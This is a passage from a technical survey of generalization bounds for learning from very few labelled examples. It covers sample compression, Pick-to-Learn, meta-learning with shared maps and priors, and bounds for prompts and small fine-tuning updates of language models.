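The "worst" example can be the one whose true label the predictor considers least probable. The final list is the compressed sample. The procedure is stable because an unused example was never the worst, so removing it changes none of the picks. The user counts the examples on the list and looks up the stable bound for that number. If the procedure stops after three picks from thirty messages, the bound is 31%.

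The initial predictor must not depend on the examples in the loop, but the user can train it on others. If the user trains it on twelve of the thirty messages and runs the loop on the other eighteen, the bound is 21.5% when the initial predictor labels all eighteen correctly and 32% when the loop stops after one pick. A held-out test on the same eighteen gives bounds of 15.3% with no errors and 23.8% with one. Pick-to-Learn's bounds are looser in both cases, but after a mistake it retrains on the example the predictor got wrong, which the held-out test does not do.

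The 2023 experiments compared the methods on the task of telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The figures are averages over sixty separate training sets with δ = 0.035, for the split that gave each method its best bound.

| Method | Bound on the error | Error on 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Held-out test | 12.9% | 7.9% |
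| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% |

In a second experiment with only 200 examples, the task was to predict a noisy curve to within 0.1. Pick-to-Learn had an average bound of 17.2% and missed on 6.4% of new points, while the held-out test had a bound of 25.0% and its predictor missed on 17.3%. Part of this gap arises because the training method minimises the overall size of the errors, and only Pick-to-Learn directs it to the points where the error exceeds 0.1.

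*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that can stop before the predictor fits every example and adds the remaining mistakes to k. Since a pick and a mistake count equally, another round lowers the bound only if it removes at least two mistakes. With thirty examples, it is therefore worth stopping early when the last few labels look like noise. The user may also run the loop to several lengths and choose among the results, after dividing δ by the number of lengths.

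### Results with larger datasets

Bazinet and colleagues extended the union-bound version to losses other than zero-one loss. They replace the binomial tail with the binary kl, which adds a logarithmic term, as it does in PAC-Bayes. When three of thirty examples are kept and there are no errors, their bound is 47%.

They then trained neural networks with Pick-to-Learn to distinguish pairs of digits. For 0 against 8, the networks kept about 92 of 10,597 training images and misclassified 0.25% of new images. With δ = 0.01, the kl bound was 5.05% and the binomial version 5.00%. The stable bound was far lower. The paper prints it as 1.04%, but this appears to be an error, because the paper's formula gives about 1.25%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, thanks Paccagnan for finding a mistake in its code for this bound, which may explain the difference.

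The kl bound was lowest about halfway through training. For the digits 4 and 9, stopping there reduced the bound from 10.5% to 8.6% but raised the error on new images from 0.8% to 1.1%. The user can choose the stopping point after seeing the results, because the kl bound holds for every step at once.

Bazinet and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 66 million weights to classify product reviews as positive or negative. With Pick-to-Learn, the model misclassified 5.6% of new reviews, and the bound on its error was 13.9%. Ordinary training gave an error of 4.2%. On the full set of ten digits, where the loss measured how much probability the network gave to the right answer, Pick-to-Learn's bound was 0.83, much looser than the 0.011 from a PAC-Bayes method. Unlike Pick-to-Learn, the PAC-Bayes method trains the network to lower the bound.

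The smallest training set had 827 examples and came from a group of five tasks in which decision forests predicted quantities such as the strength of concrete. On these tasks, the bounds on the typical error were 1.6 to 3.7 times the error measured on new data, and ordinary training gave more accurate forests on all five. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) applies the same bound to networks that learn several tasks in sequence.

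These experiments therefore provide little evidence about learning from thirty examples. Keeping 1% of 10,000 images leaves nearly all of them for testing, but with thirty examples, keeping even one uses 3% of the data, and keeping eight makes the stable bound vacuous.

### Can every learnable class be compressed?

One class that compresses easily is the set of rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, each of which labels the points inside it as positive. The smallest rectangle around the positive examples depends on at most four of them, one for each side, and the VC dimension d is also 4. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth proposed the sample compression conjecture, that a size of order d is always enough. This order cannot be improved in general, since some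 classes need at least d examples.

Early general schemes kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. In 2016 Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, found the first scheme whose size depends only on the VC dimension d, but it grows exponentially with d. In November 2026 Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d bits of extra information suffice for every class of VC dimension d. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously.

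The scheme rebuilds a weighted vote of predictors from the class. The sender and the receiver first agree on an order for all predictors in the class. Most of the kept examples are used to select the voters, and their labels don't matter. For each way the class can label these points, the first predictor in the order with that labelling joins the vote. A smaller number of examples, of order d log d, are kept with their labels and used to set the weights. The receiver does this by replaying a standard procedure that reduces the weight of voters that mislabel these examples.

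The difficult step is to find a small set of points whose voters suffice. The sender adds points in batches of order d log d. Each batch splits groups of predictors that agreed on all earlier points, which raises the groups' entropy, a measure of how evenly they share the weight, by at least a fixed amount. Sauer's lemma limits the number of groups and therefore their entropy, so the process must stop after on the order of d log d batches. The total is on the order of d² log² d points.

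The theorem proves the weaker form of the conjecture, that a size polynomial in d is enough. Whether a size of order d is enough remains open. The rebuilt vote also need not belong to the class. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026), from the same month, shows that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but the size of that scheme is again exponential in d.

The theorem gives no useful bound for a user with thirty examples. With the constants in the proof, the scheme may keep more than two billion examples when d = 1, so it could keep all thirty and leave none to test the classifier. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a class with d = 3 would need about 23 of the thirty, and the remaining seven would give an error bound of 92%, before counting the extra bits. For lines in the plane, the support vector machine already needs only three. The theorem doesn't improve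 the rate for large samples either, since a compression bound based on this scheme needs roughly d² examples, while the best learners need a number proportional to d.

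## Guarantees learned from related tasks

The bounds that still work at thirty examples depend on something the user fixed before seeing those examples, such as a short list of predictors or a prior. Related tasks can supply these. For example, an email provider that already filters mail for a thousand customers can use what it has learned about spam in general to choose the list or prior for a new customer who has labelled only thirty messages.

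### Tasks drawn from a distribution of tasks

Most of the theory uses Jonathan Baxter's two-level model. Each task, here one customer's mail, is a draw from an unknown distribution of tasks, and the labelled examples for that task are draws from that customer's mail. The learner sees t earlier tasks with n examples each. In meta-learning the goal is to do well on future tasks, while in multi-task learning only the t given tasks matter.

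The model supports two kinds of guarantee. The first bounds the error averaged over future tasks, and the provider can compute it before a new customer labels any examples. But an average error of at most 10% still allows one customer in five to have an error of 50%. This guarantee also assumes that new customers come from the same distribution as the old ones.

The other guarantee bounds the error on this particular customer's mail. What the provider learned from other people's mail is independent of the thirty new messages, so all the earlier bounds apply to it unchanged. For example, if the provider's existing filter makes no errors on the thirty messages, its true error for this customer is at most 9.5%, however unusual the customer is.

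### A shared map from d features to k

Suppose each text is a list of d = 768 numbers and each task has its own linear classifier. For a task learned alone, the VC dimension is 769, so the VC bound gives no useful guarantee from thirty examples. But the tasks may all depend on the same few combinations of the 768 numbers, such as how commercial a text sounds and how urgent. A linear map then reduces each text to k numbers, and each task needs only a linear classifier on those k numbers, which has VC dimension k + 1.

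If k = 2 and the user knows the map, the new task is to find a line in the plane. By the stable compression bound, a support vector machine that separates the thirty mapped texts then has an error of at most 31%. The bound rises to 40% for k = 4 and 48% for k = 6, and it can exceed 50% with more dimensions.

Under stronger assumptions, we can compare the best possible learners with and without the map. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) considers two classes that form round, normally distributed clouds with opposite centres at distance R from the origin. Without the map, every learner needs on the order of d/R⁴ examples for a small error. Knowing the map reduces the problem to k dimensions, so the requirement falls to the order of k/R⁴. For d = 768 and k = 5, that is about 150 times fewer examples.

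The user normally has to learn the map too. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, calculated the VC dimension of all t classifiers together. If t is at most k, this dimension is t(d + 1), the same as for separate learning, because the map can store each task's own classifier. With more than k tasks, it is of the order dk + kt. The dk term comes from the map, which the tasks share, so each task needs a number of examples proportional to dk/t + k. For d = 768 and k = 5, this sum is 43 with 100 tasks and 9 with 1,000, compared with 769 for a task learned alone.

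More tasks therefore reduce only the shared part. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) gives a similar upper bound, in which the number of examples needed per task falls at best in proportion to 1/t.

### Learning the map from k + 2 examples per task

If the goal is only to find the map, each task needs far fewer examples. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that k + 2 examples per task are enough and k + 1 are not, provided that some map allows a perfect classifier for every task.

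A flat surface in k dimensions can separate any k + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. If each task has k + 1 examples, every map that puts them in general position therefore fits every task, and the data are not enough to identify the right map. With k + 2 points, a flat surface can separate all but two of the 2^(k+2) possible labellings. For k = 1, the map places three points on a line, and a threshold fails only if the middle point's label differs from both its neighbours' labels.

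The learner tries all maps and picks the one that leaves the fewest tasks with inseparable examples. The right map leaves no such tasks. If a wrong map removes everything relevant, so that the labels look like coin tosses, a task has inseparable examples with probability 1/2^(k+1). That is one task in four for k = 1, one in 64 for k = 5 and one in 2,048 for k = 10.

A map that is only slightly wrong is harder to detect. Suppose that, after the map, the best classifier for a task still has an error of ε. A large sample from this task, of roughly k/ε points, would almost certainly be inseparable. By a theorem that Paul Kirchberger proved in 1903, it would then contain k + 2 points that are inseparable on their own. The k + 2 examples in the learner's data are like a random pick from the large sample, so they have a small but positive chance of being such a group. This chance shrinks roughly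 like ε^(k+2), and the number of tasks must grow to match:

t = (dk² + ln(1/δ)) · O(ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2).

The number of tasks grows linearly with d and exponentially with k, but falls steeply as the number of examples per task increases. The table uses d = 768, k = 2 and ε = 10%, with all hidden constants set to 1.

| Examples per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 4 (k + 2) | about 860 million |
| 46 | about 1.6 million |
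| 461 | about 770 |

The last row is for a different kind of learner, which needs the whole training set for each new task instead of outputting a map. It also works if no perfect map exists. These numbers are upper limits from proofs, so fewer tasks may be enough, but the proofs give no reason to expect a good map from a few dozen tiny datasets.

Even with the right map, k + 2 examples are too few to learn an accurate classifier for a single task, which takes at least on the order of (k + 1)/ε examples. For k = 2 and ε = 10%, k + 2 is 4 and (k + 1)/ε is 30. Four points in the plane give information about the map only when combined with four from each of thousands of other tasks.

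The minimum of k + 2 applies when nothing is known about the distribution of the inputs. For linear regression, where labels are real numbers, researchers have needed fewer examples by making stronger assumptions. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (2021) notes that an earlier analysis required on the order of d examples per task, which is enough to solve each task on its own. Its own method needs a number of examples per task that grows only with the logarithm of t. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) bounds the number of tasks needed when each has a single example.

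### One prior for all tasks

PAC-Bayes bounds can also share information between tasks by learning the prior. Foong and colleagues learned the priors in their experiment from 80,000 similar tasks. A multi-task bound instead learns the prior from the same tasks whose error it bounds, and adds a penalty term to account for this.

Suppose a provider trains the filter with a threshold between 0 and 1 for 100 customers, using thirty messages from each. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence averages 3.0 per customer. If, for every customer, all the thresholds that fit the thirty messages lie in the same fifth of the range, a prior that is uniform over that fifth lowers each KL divergence by ln 5, or 1.6, and the average falls to 1.4. Because the provider did not know in advance which fifth to use, the bound must include an extra ln 5 for the choice, but only once for all 100 customers. The PAC-Bayes-kl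 bound on the average error of the 100 filters falls from 9.7% to 4.9%, while the actual average error is about 2.2%.

In general, the user fixes a distribution over priors, called the hyper-prior, before seeing the data and chooses another, the hyper-posterior, afterwards. The total penalty is the KL divergence between these two plus, for each task, the KL divergence from the learned prior to that task's posterior. Sharing a prior helps if the tasks' posteriors are close to one another.

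A guarantee for future tasks needs a further term. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, allow the learner to choose any learning method for future tasks, not just a prior. If A is the KL divergence for choosing the method and B is the total charge just described, the average error on future tasks is at most the average training error plus

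√((A + ln(4√t/δ))/(2t)) + √((A + B + ln(8nt/δ) + 1)/(2nt)).

The first root covers the uncertainty about which tasks will come. It shrinks only with the number of tasks, because more examples of the old tasks give no information about new ones. The second root covers the uncertainty within each task. Once there are many tasks, adding more no longer shrinks this root, because B contains one KL divergence per task.

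The next table shows this for thirty examples per task, no training errors and a KL divergence of 3 per task. It leaves out the terms for choosing the method and the prior. The last column uses a newer bound that replaces the square roots with the binary kl, from *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025).

| Earlier tasks | First root | Second root | Sum | Newer bound |
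|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 26% | 79% | 68% |
| 100 | 18% | 23% | 41% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 22% | 24% | 18% |

A useful guarantee for future tasks therefore takes about a hundred earlier ones, even when they are closely related.

Zakerinia and colleagues tested their bound on linear classifiers with two features and five examples per task. Their bound on the error fell below 100% with ten tasks, while older bounds needed at least twenty. But with ten tasks and δ = 0.05, the two root terms alone add 84 percentage points to the bound, which keeps it well above the 50% error of a coin toss.

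Predictors improve with fewer tasks than the guarantees need. In another experiment, the learner trained on ten handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with 600 images and its own assignment of labels to digits. Its error on new tasks with 100 images was 7.9%, compared with 19.6% for learning each task separately. It is less clear how the quality of a learned prior depends on the number of tasks, and *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) leaves this question to future work.

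When tasks have different numbers of examples, the average error can be taken over tasks or over examples. Suppose each customer is a task, and one has 3,000 labelled messages and an error of 5%, while another has 30 and an error of 45%. The average error is 25% over customers but 5.4% over messages. Zakerinia and Lampert give bounds for both averages. A low bound on the average over messages is of little use to the customer with 30 messages, whose error could still be high.

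### Bounds for neural networks

*From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) gave the first multi-task error bounds below 100% for deep networks. Each network starts from the same random weights and may change them only along a few directions. Training finds these directions using all the tasks together, and finds how far to move along each one separately for each task. For 30 digit-recognition tasks, the shared directions required 650 numbers and each task required ten more, an average of about 32 per task, compared with 400 for a task learned alone.

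A network specified by fewer numbers can be described in fewer bits, which makes the Occam's razor bound tighter. The learned directions are already fixed before a new task, so only the new task's own numbers count towards the description length. The table gives bounds on the error.

| Data | Tasks × examples | Old tasks, learned separately | Old tasks, learned together | New task, from scratch | New task, with learned directions |
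|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 30 × 2,000 | 61% | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| Census tables, two classes | 60 × 900 | 57% | 39% | 55% | 40% |
| Product texts, two classes | 60 × 2,000 | 33% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 30 × 1,248 | 66% | 28% | 70% | 28% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 × 450 | 99% | 83% | 98% | 85% |

Learning the census tasks together made their vacuous bound informative, but all of these tasks have at least 450 examples. Each census network is described by five numbers from a list of ten values, so there are 100,000 possible networks. If the directions and the list were fixed and one of these networks fitted thirty examples of a new task perfectly, the finite-class bound on its error would be 38%. The census data are too noisy for a perfect fit, since the networks were wrong on about a third of the examples.

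### A new task unlike the old ones

If the new customer does not come from the same distribution as the old ones, the bound on the average over future tasks no longer applies, and you cannot tell this from its formula. A bound computed from the new customer's own thirty messages stays valid, but it is looser if that customer differs greatly from the old ones.

In the threshold filter example, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for a similar new customer is 20% with the prior learned from the 100 customers and 24% with the uniform prior. If the new customer's threshold lies in a different fifth of the range, the learned prior gives it no weight, so any posterior that fits the messages has infinite KL divergence from the prior and the bound is useless. To guard against this, the provider can give half of the prior's weight to the learned fifth and spread the other half over the whole range. The bound is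 then 22% for a similar customer and 26% for a different one.

If the shared map is poor, a line may no longer separate the thirty texts, and each text it misclassifies raises the bound. For a stable compression method that keeps three examples, five mistakes are enough to push the bound above 50%.

Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, measured the effect of mismatch on neural networks. In one set of experiments, tasks differed only in which pixels of the digit images had swapped places. In another, each task was to tell two digits apart, and every new task involved a 0 or a 1, digits absent from the earlier tasks. Each new task had about 2,000 examples. The results below are for Zakerinia and colleagues' 2024 method, which learns a prior.

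| New tasks | KL divergence from the learned prior | Bound | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels swapped | 64 | 5% | 2% |
| 200 pixels swapped | 160 | 11% | 3% |
| 300 pixels swapped | 224 | 15% | 4% |
| New pairs of digits | 661 | 68% | 35% |

The bounds in the first row are low partly because the tasks were so similar that a single fixed predictor for all of them had an error of only 4%. With thirty examples, even a KL divergence of 64 would give a bound of 90%.

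Leblanc and colleagues proposed a method that works better when tasks differ. They train one network to pick a few examples of a task, and sometimes a short message, and another to build a predictor from these. This gives a sample compression bound, which depends on how much the first network passes to the second, not on how far the new predictor is from the old ones. On the new pairs of digits, the best version had a bound of 28% and an error of 16%.

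The method kept one example and a 64-bit message, which would give an error bound of 83% with thirty examples, even with no training errors. On a simpler problem with points in the plane, three examples and no message were enough after training on 300 tasks, which would lower the bound to 34% under the same conditions. In the test closest to thirty examples, each task was to tell apart two kinds of photographs using at most 200 examples. All the methods, old and new, had bounds above 50%.

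### Choosing which tasks to learn from

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, showed that a provider can't always avoid mismatch by letting an algorithm pick the relevant customers, even if the same classifier is best for every task. The best selection may leave some tasks out, and it may be impossible to tell which ones from the data alone. Given the data and a ranking of the tasks by their distance to the new one, a simple procedure does almost as well as possible.

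Suppose we only want to know whether a certain sender is a spammer, and many customers have each labelled thirty of the sender's messages. One customer labels correctly 82% of the time, and all the others toss coins. If we know which customer is reliable, we can use that customer's majority label and almost never be wrong. Pooling the labels of 100 customers gives the wrong answer about 36% of the time, because random variation in the coin tosses often outweighs the reliable customer's labels. With 100 customers, the reliable one usually stands out, since few others give nearly all messages the same label. With 100,000 customers, about 16 coin-tossers will label at least 25 of their thirty messages "spam", and about as many will label at least 25 "legitimate".

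Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that more examples per task do not remove this obstacle when there are enough tasks. However, for thirty examples per task and a medium level of label noise, their theorem requires 30^30 tasks. It is an open question whether an algorithm can always find the useful tasks when the number of tasks is realistic. Hanneke and Xu advise designers of such algorithms to use additional information, such as which sources are most relevant.

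The transfer exponent ρ describes how relevant the old task is to the new one, based on how well a low error on the old task carries over. Roughly, n examples of the old task are as useful as n^(1/ρ) examples of the new one, so 10,000 old examples are as useful as about 100 new ones if ρ = 2 and ten if ρ = 4.

Shared maps have the same weakness, because a few unusual or corrupted tasks can distort the map for all the others (*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, 2025). In *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, Tian and Gu (2023) designed two methods for tasks whose maps are similar but not identical. Both methods beat learning each task separately if the maps are similar enough and there are few outliers, and do at least as well even if the maps differ.

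## Pretrained models: prompts, small updates and examples in context

A user with thirty labelled messages rarely has to train a classifier from scratch. They can adapt a large language model already trained on a huge collection of text, usually by writing an instruction (a prompt), making a small change to the model's weights, or putting some of the labelled messages into the prompt as examples. The pretrained model supplies almost the whole predictor, whereas related tasks could supply only a prior or a shared map.

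The number of weights in the model does not appear in the bound, as long as the company fixed them without using the thirty messages. If the user uses the messages to choose among ten prompts, the class contains ten predictors, each of which is the model combined with one prompt. M is therefore 10 whether the model has a million weights or a trillion.

### What thirty examples can pay for

We can measure this charge in bits. Choosing one of M equally weighted options costs log₂ M bits. In the weighted finite-class bound, a predictor with weight π(h) costs b = log₂(1/π(h)) bits, and if it makes no training errors its bound is

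ε = 1 − 2^(−(b + log₂(1/δ))/n).

With δ = 0.05, the confidence level takes up 4.3 bits, so at thirty examples the bound reaches 50% when the choice takes 25.7 bits. Each example offsets one bit at that level because a predictor that guesses gets each label right with probability one half, so each example halves, on average, the number of guessers that still fit the data. A lower bound on the error needs more examples per bit, and keeping it at 10% takes 6.6 examples for every bit.

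Errors reduce the budget quickly:

| Errors in 30 examples | Bits available for a bound below 50% | Bits available for a bound below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | none |
| 10 | 0.02 | none |

Choosing one of ten prompts that the user wrote in advance takes 3.3 bits, and choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. Storing two weights at 16 bits each takes 32 bits, which is already too many.

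### Prompts weighted by a language model

The first tight bounds of this kind were for image classifiers. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. A CLIP classifier has a short description of each class and assigns an image to the class whose description is closest. Akinwande and colleagues built the descriptions with a search that tries every token in CLIP's vocabulary and keeps the one that most reduces the training error. They also tested descriptions other people had written by hand.

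They then used a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to set the weights. A language model gives every text a probability, so natural-sounding prompts get large weights and strings of random tokens get tiny ones. The probabilities are fixed before anyone sees the images. The search can use any method, because the bound depends only on the final prompt. The bound also requires the weights to add up to at most 1 over prompts of all lengths. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over the prompts of each length, so each weight must include the probability of the token that ends the prompt.

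On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the bound for the hand-written prompts was 31.9%, and their error on new images was 25.6%. Giving all prompts equal weight raised the bound to 44.8%. Earlier bounds for whole neural networks on ImageNet that also used none of the data to choose the prior were 93% or higher.

The results were much weaker with few images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 20 images per class gave an error bound of 63.4%, and the classifier was wrong on 13.8% of new images. The bound is still below the 90% error of random guessing. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features was wrong on only 3.8% of new images, but its bound was 259%. The less accurate classifier had the lower bound because bounds of this kind add a small penalty for a short text and a large one for a long list of weights.

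The search also did not memorise noise. When Akinwande and colleagues randomly flipped some training labels, training and test accuracy fell together, whereas the networks in Zhang's experiment fitted random labels almost perfectly.

With thirty examples and two classes, even one freely chosen token per class takes 31.2 bits to specify, and the error bound is 56% without any training errors. A shorter list of candidate tokens lowers the bound. In one experiment, Akinwande and colleagues kept only the tokens to which the language model assigned the highest probability given the class names. This left as few as 185 tokens, with a small loss of accuracy. One token per class from a list of 185 takes 15.1 bits to specify and gives a bound of 36%.

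### How long a prompt can be

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, bound the gap between training and true success rates for all prompts of up to L tokens at once. With T tokens in the vocabulary, the gap is at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(ln(1/δ)/2))/√n.

The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a one-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and thirty examples, the formula gives 192 percentage points. Counting the 50,000 possible prompts directly gives a bound of 37% if the best prompt makes no errors, so most of the looseness comes from the formula.

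The lower bound is more informative at this size. It uses a model and a distribution constructed so that some prompt of a given length fits the whole sample but fails on almost everything else. With thirty examples, 14 tokens are enough for such a prompt to exist with 95% probability, and that prompt is wrong on at least 95% of new inputs. This happens because every possible sample has its own prompt, which makes the model return stored answers for that sample. The model is artificial, but it shows that no bound based on prompt length alone can guarantee that a prompt the length of an ordinary sentence will generalise from thirty examples. A better bound has to use the fact that some sentences are more plausible than others.

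### An experiment with 160 examples

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to reduce the number of bits needed to encode a prompt by giving the language model some context. The task was to decide whether an online comment is hate speech, and the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. In some runs, the probability of a prompt was conditional on an introductory text that described it as a prompt for classifying hate speech. A question about hate speech is much more likely after this introduction, so it takes fewer bits to encode. An automatic procedure then edited the prompts step by step to minimise the bound itself.

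| Prompt | Introductory text | Price in bits | Training error | Error on new comments | Bound at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (hand-written) | none | 57 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 197.7% |
| The same | about hate speech | 39 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% |
| Long question, optimised for accuracy | about hate speech | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163.0% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | none | 64 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
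| "Is this hate speech?" | about hate speech | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | learned from earlier prompts | 42 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The long question, which lists characteristics such as race and religion, had the lowest training error but did no better on new comments than the hand-written prompt. The two prompts with the lowest error on new comments both came from runs that penalised improbable wording. However, the 95% intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment cannot show that the penalty improved the predictors.

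The bounds in the table are not directly comparable because the editing procedure tested promising prompts on more examples. The figures are consistent with sample sizes of 40 for the hand-written prompt, 80 or 120 for the three prompts with weaker bounds, and 160 for the winning prompt. Madras and colleagues therefore also computed every bound as if n were 160. This lowered the bound in the first row to 81.8%, but the winning prompt's bound of 46.8% was still the lowest.

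These adjusted values don't follow from the formula that the paper prints, which is

training error + √(2 · training error · B) + 2B,

where B is the price in natural logarithms plus ln(2√n/δ), divided by n. All six match it only if the last term is B instead of 2B. For the best prompt, the price is 17.4, n is 160 and B is 0.143. The printed formula gives 61.2%, and the version with the halved term gives 46.8%.

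Neither is the tightest bound the data allow. Solving the binary kl condition directly gives 37.0%. For a single prompt with 21 errors in 160 examples, the weighted finite-class bound with the exact binomial tail gives 33.6%. The 46.8% in the table is higher than necessary, but it is still a valid upper bound if the number of examples was fixed in advance.

That condition did not hold, because the procedure decided how many examples each prompt received after seeing how well that prompt did. A prompt may look good at 120 examples by luck, and that luck then affects whether the procedure stops or continues. If the only possible sizes were 40, 80, 120 and 160 and the examples came in random order, dividing δ by four fixes the problem and raises the bound from 33.6% to about 34.6%. The betting bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once would also work.

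The introductory text in the last row of the table was optimised on prompts that had done well in an earlier run, which makes the prior data-dependent. For the bound to be valid, that run must also have used different examples from those used to compute the bound.

If the user had written "Is this hate speech?" before seeing any labels, 21 errors in 160 would give a bound of about 17%, so the search doubled the bound. A person might have written the winning prompt at the start, so in this case writing a few candidates and testing them would have given a tighter bound for the same predictor.

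With only thirty examples, the prompt's 25.1 bits make the bound loose. At 95% confidence, it would be 49.4% with no training errors and 64% with three. A predictor with a true error of 11.2% gets all thirty comments right only about 3% of the time. Choosing among ten prompts fixed in advance adds much less to the bound, which is 16.2% for the best prompt if it makes no errors and 32.0% if it makes three.

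### Small changes to the weights

When an instruction is not enough for a task, users train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. This usually changes all the weights or adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The original weights again add nothing to the bound, which grows with the number of bits needed to describe the change.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed bounds for a training method in which the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes correct answers more likely. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

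An ordinary adapter has far too many weights for a useful bound. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large adapter first, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. The large adapter's size does not loosen the bound, which depends only on the final adapter. The small adapter, called TinyLoRA, combines fixed random matrices, and only the coefficients are trained. They then rounded each coefficient to one of five values. The final adapters took up about 14,800 times less space than the large ones and kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy. Training the small adapter directly made the bounds 15 percentage points worse on average.

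A language model draws each token at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This makes generalisation harder to bound. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind these draws as part of the data. With those numbers fixed, the answer depends only on the question and the weights, so the usual argument applies. They sampled 64 answers per question, which made this source of uncertainty negligible.

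Their guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy of the small-adapter model, and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. The second comparison matters because a guarantee below the original model's accuracy would not be evidence that the training helped. But these results used 439,000 to 2.5 million training questions. In the three domains with around half a million questions, the penalty for the limited number of questions was still 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to an adapter of several thousand bits. Thirty examples leave room for ten coefficients with five possible values each, which take 23 bits to describe. The bound on the error rate would then be 47%, and only if those ten coefficients were enough to fit every example.

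Another approach measures how sensitive training is to individual examples instead of how long the trained model takes to describe. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) replaces each weight with a range during training. The range contains every value the weight could take if one training example were replaced with any other. These ranges limit how much the loss on a new input can change. A second step allows for several replacements at once and connects the result for this training set to other training sets from the same source. For small classifiers on top of language models, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier rigorous methods. But the main theorem gives a guarantee only in expectation, and the version for a single trained model is looser.

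### Certificates that explain, and certificates that measure

Some recent bounds are meant to explain why a language model works on new text at all. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) base their bound on which of thousands of learned features are active inside a model while it reads. The fewer features the model needs, the tighter the bound. The loss measures, in bits per token, how poorly the model predicts text. Guessing at random would give a loss of 18.0 bits per token for Gemma-2B, a model with two billion weights. The bound for this model drops below that level at about 28,000 text sequences and reaches 13.6 bits at 70,000, compared with a measured loss of 6.4 bits.

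Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a plain Hoeffding bound on the finished model is tighter than theirs. At 70,000 sequences, their bound adds 6.5 bits for the features, while Hoeffding's inequality would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. With thirty sequences, Hoeffding's inequality would add about 4 bits, so the plain bound would be better than random guessing with a thousandth of the data. They derive their own bound because the plain one treats the model as a black box and does not explain why it generalises. This is no disadvantage for a user who has to decide whether to rely on the model.

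### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The user pastes in some labelled messages followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern by labelling it. TabPFN, the model for small tables from earlier sections, works the same way.

Most theorems about in-context learning describe idealised models that have trained on many tasks from one family. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats each task as a separate classification problem, in which the model sees a few labelled examples and one new input. It proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, approaches the true label probabilities at the best rate any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The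 result covers the short prompts typical in practice if the number of pretraining tasks is much larger than the number of examples per prompt. A simpler type of network reaches the same rate.

Unlike a certificate, this result averages over all tasks in the family, while the user has one task. It also measures only how far the model is from the best possible prediction given the prompt, and that prediction may often be wrong if a few examples leave the task unclear.

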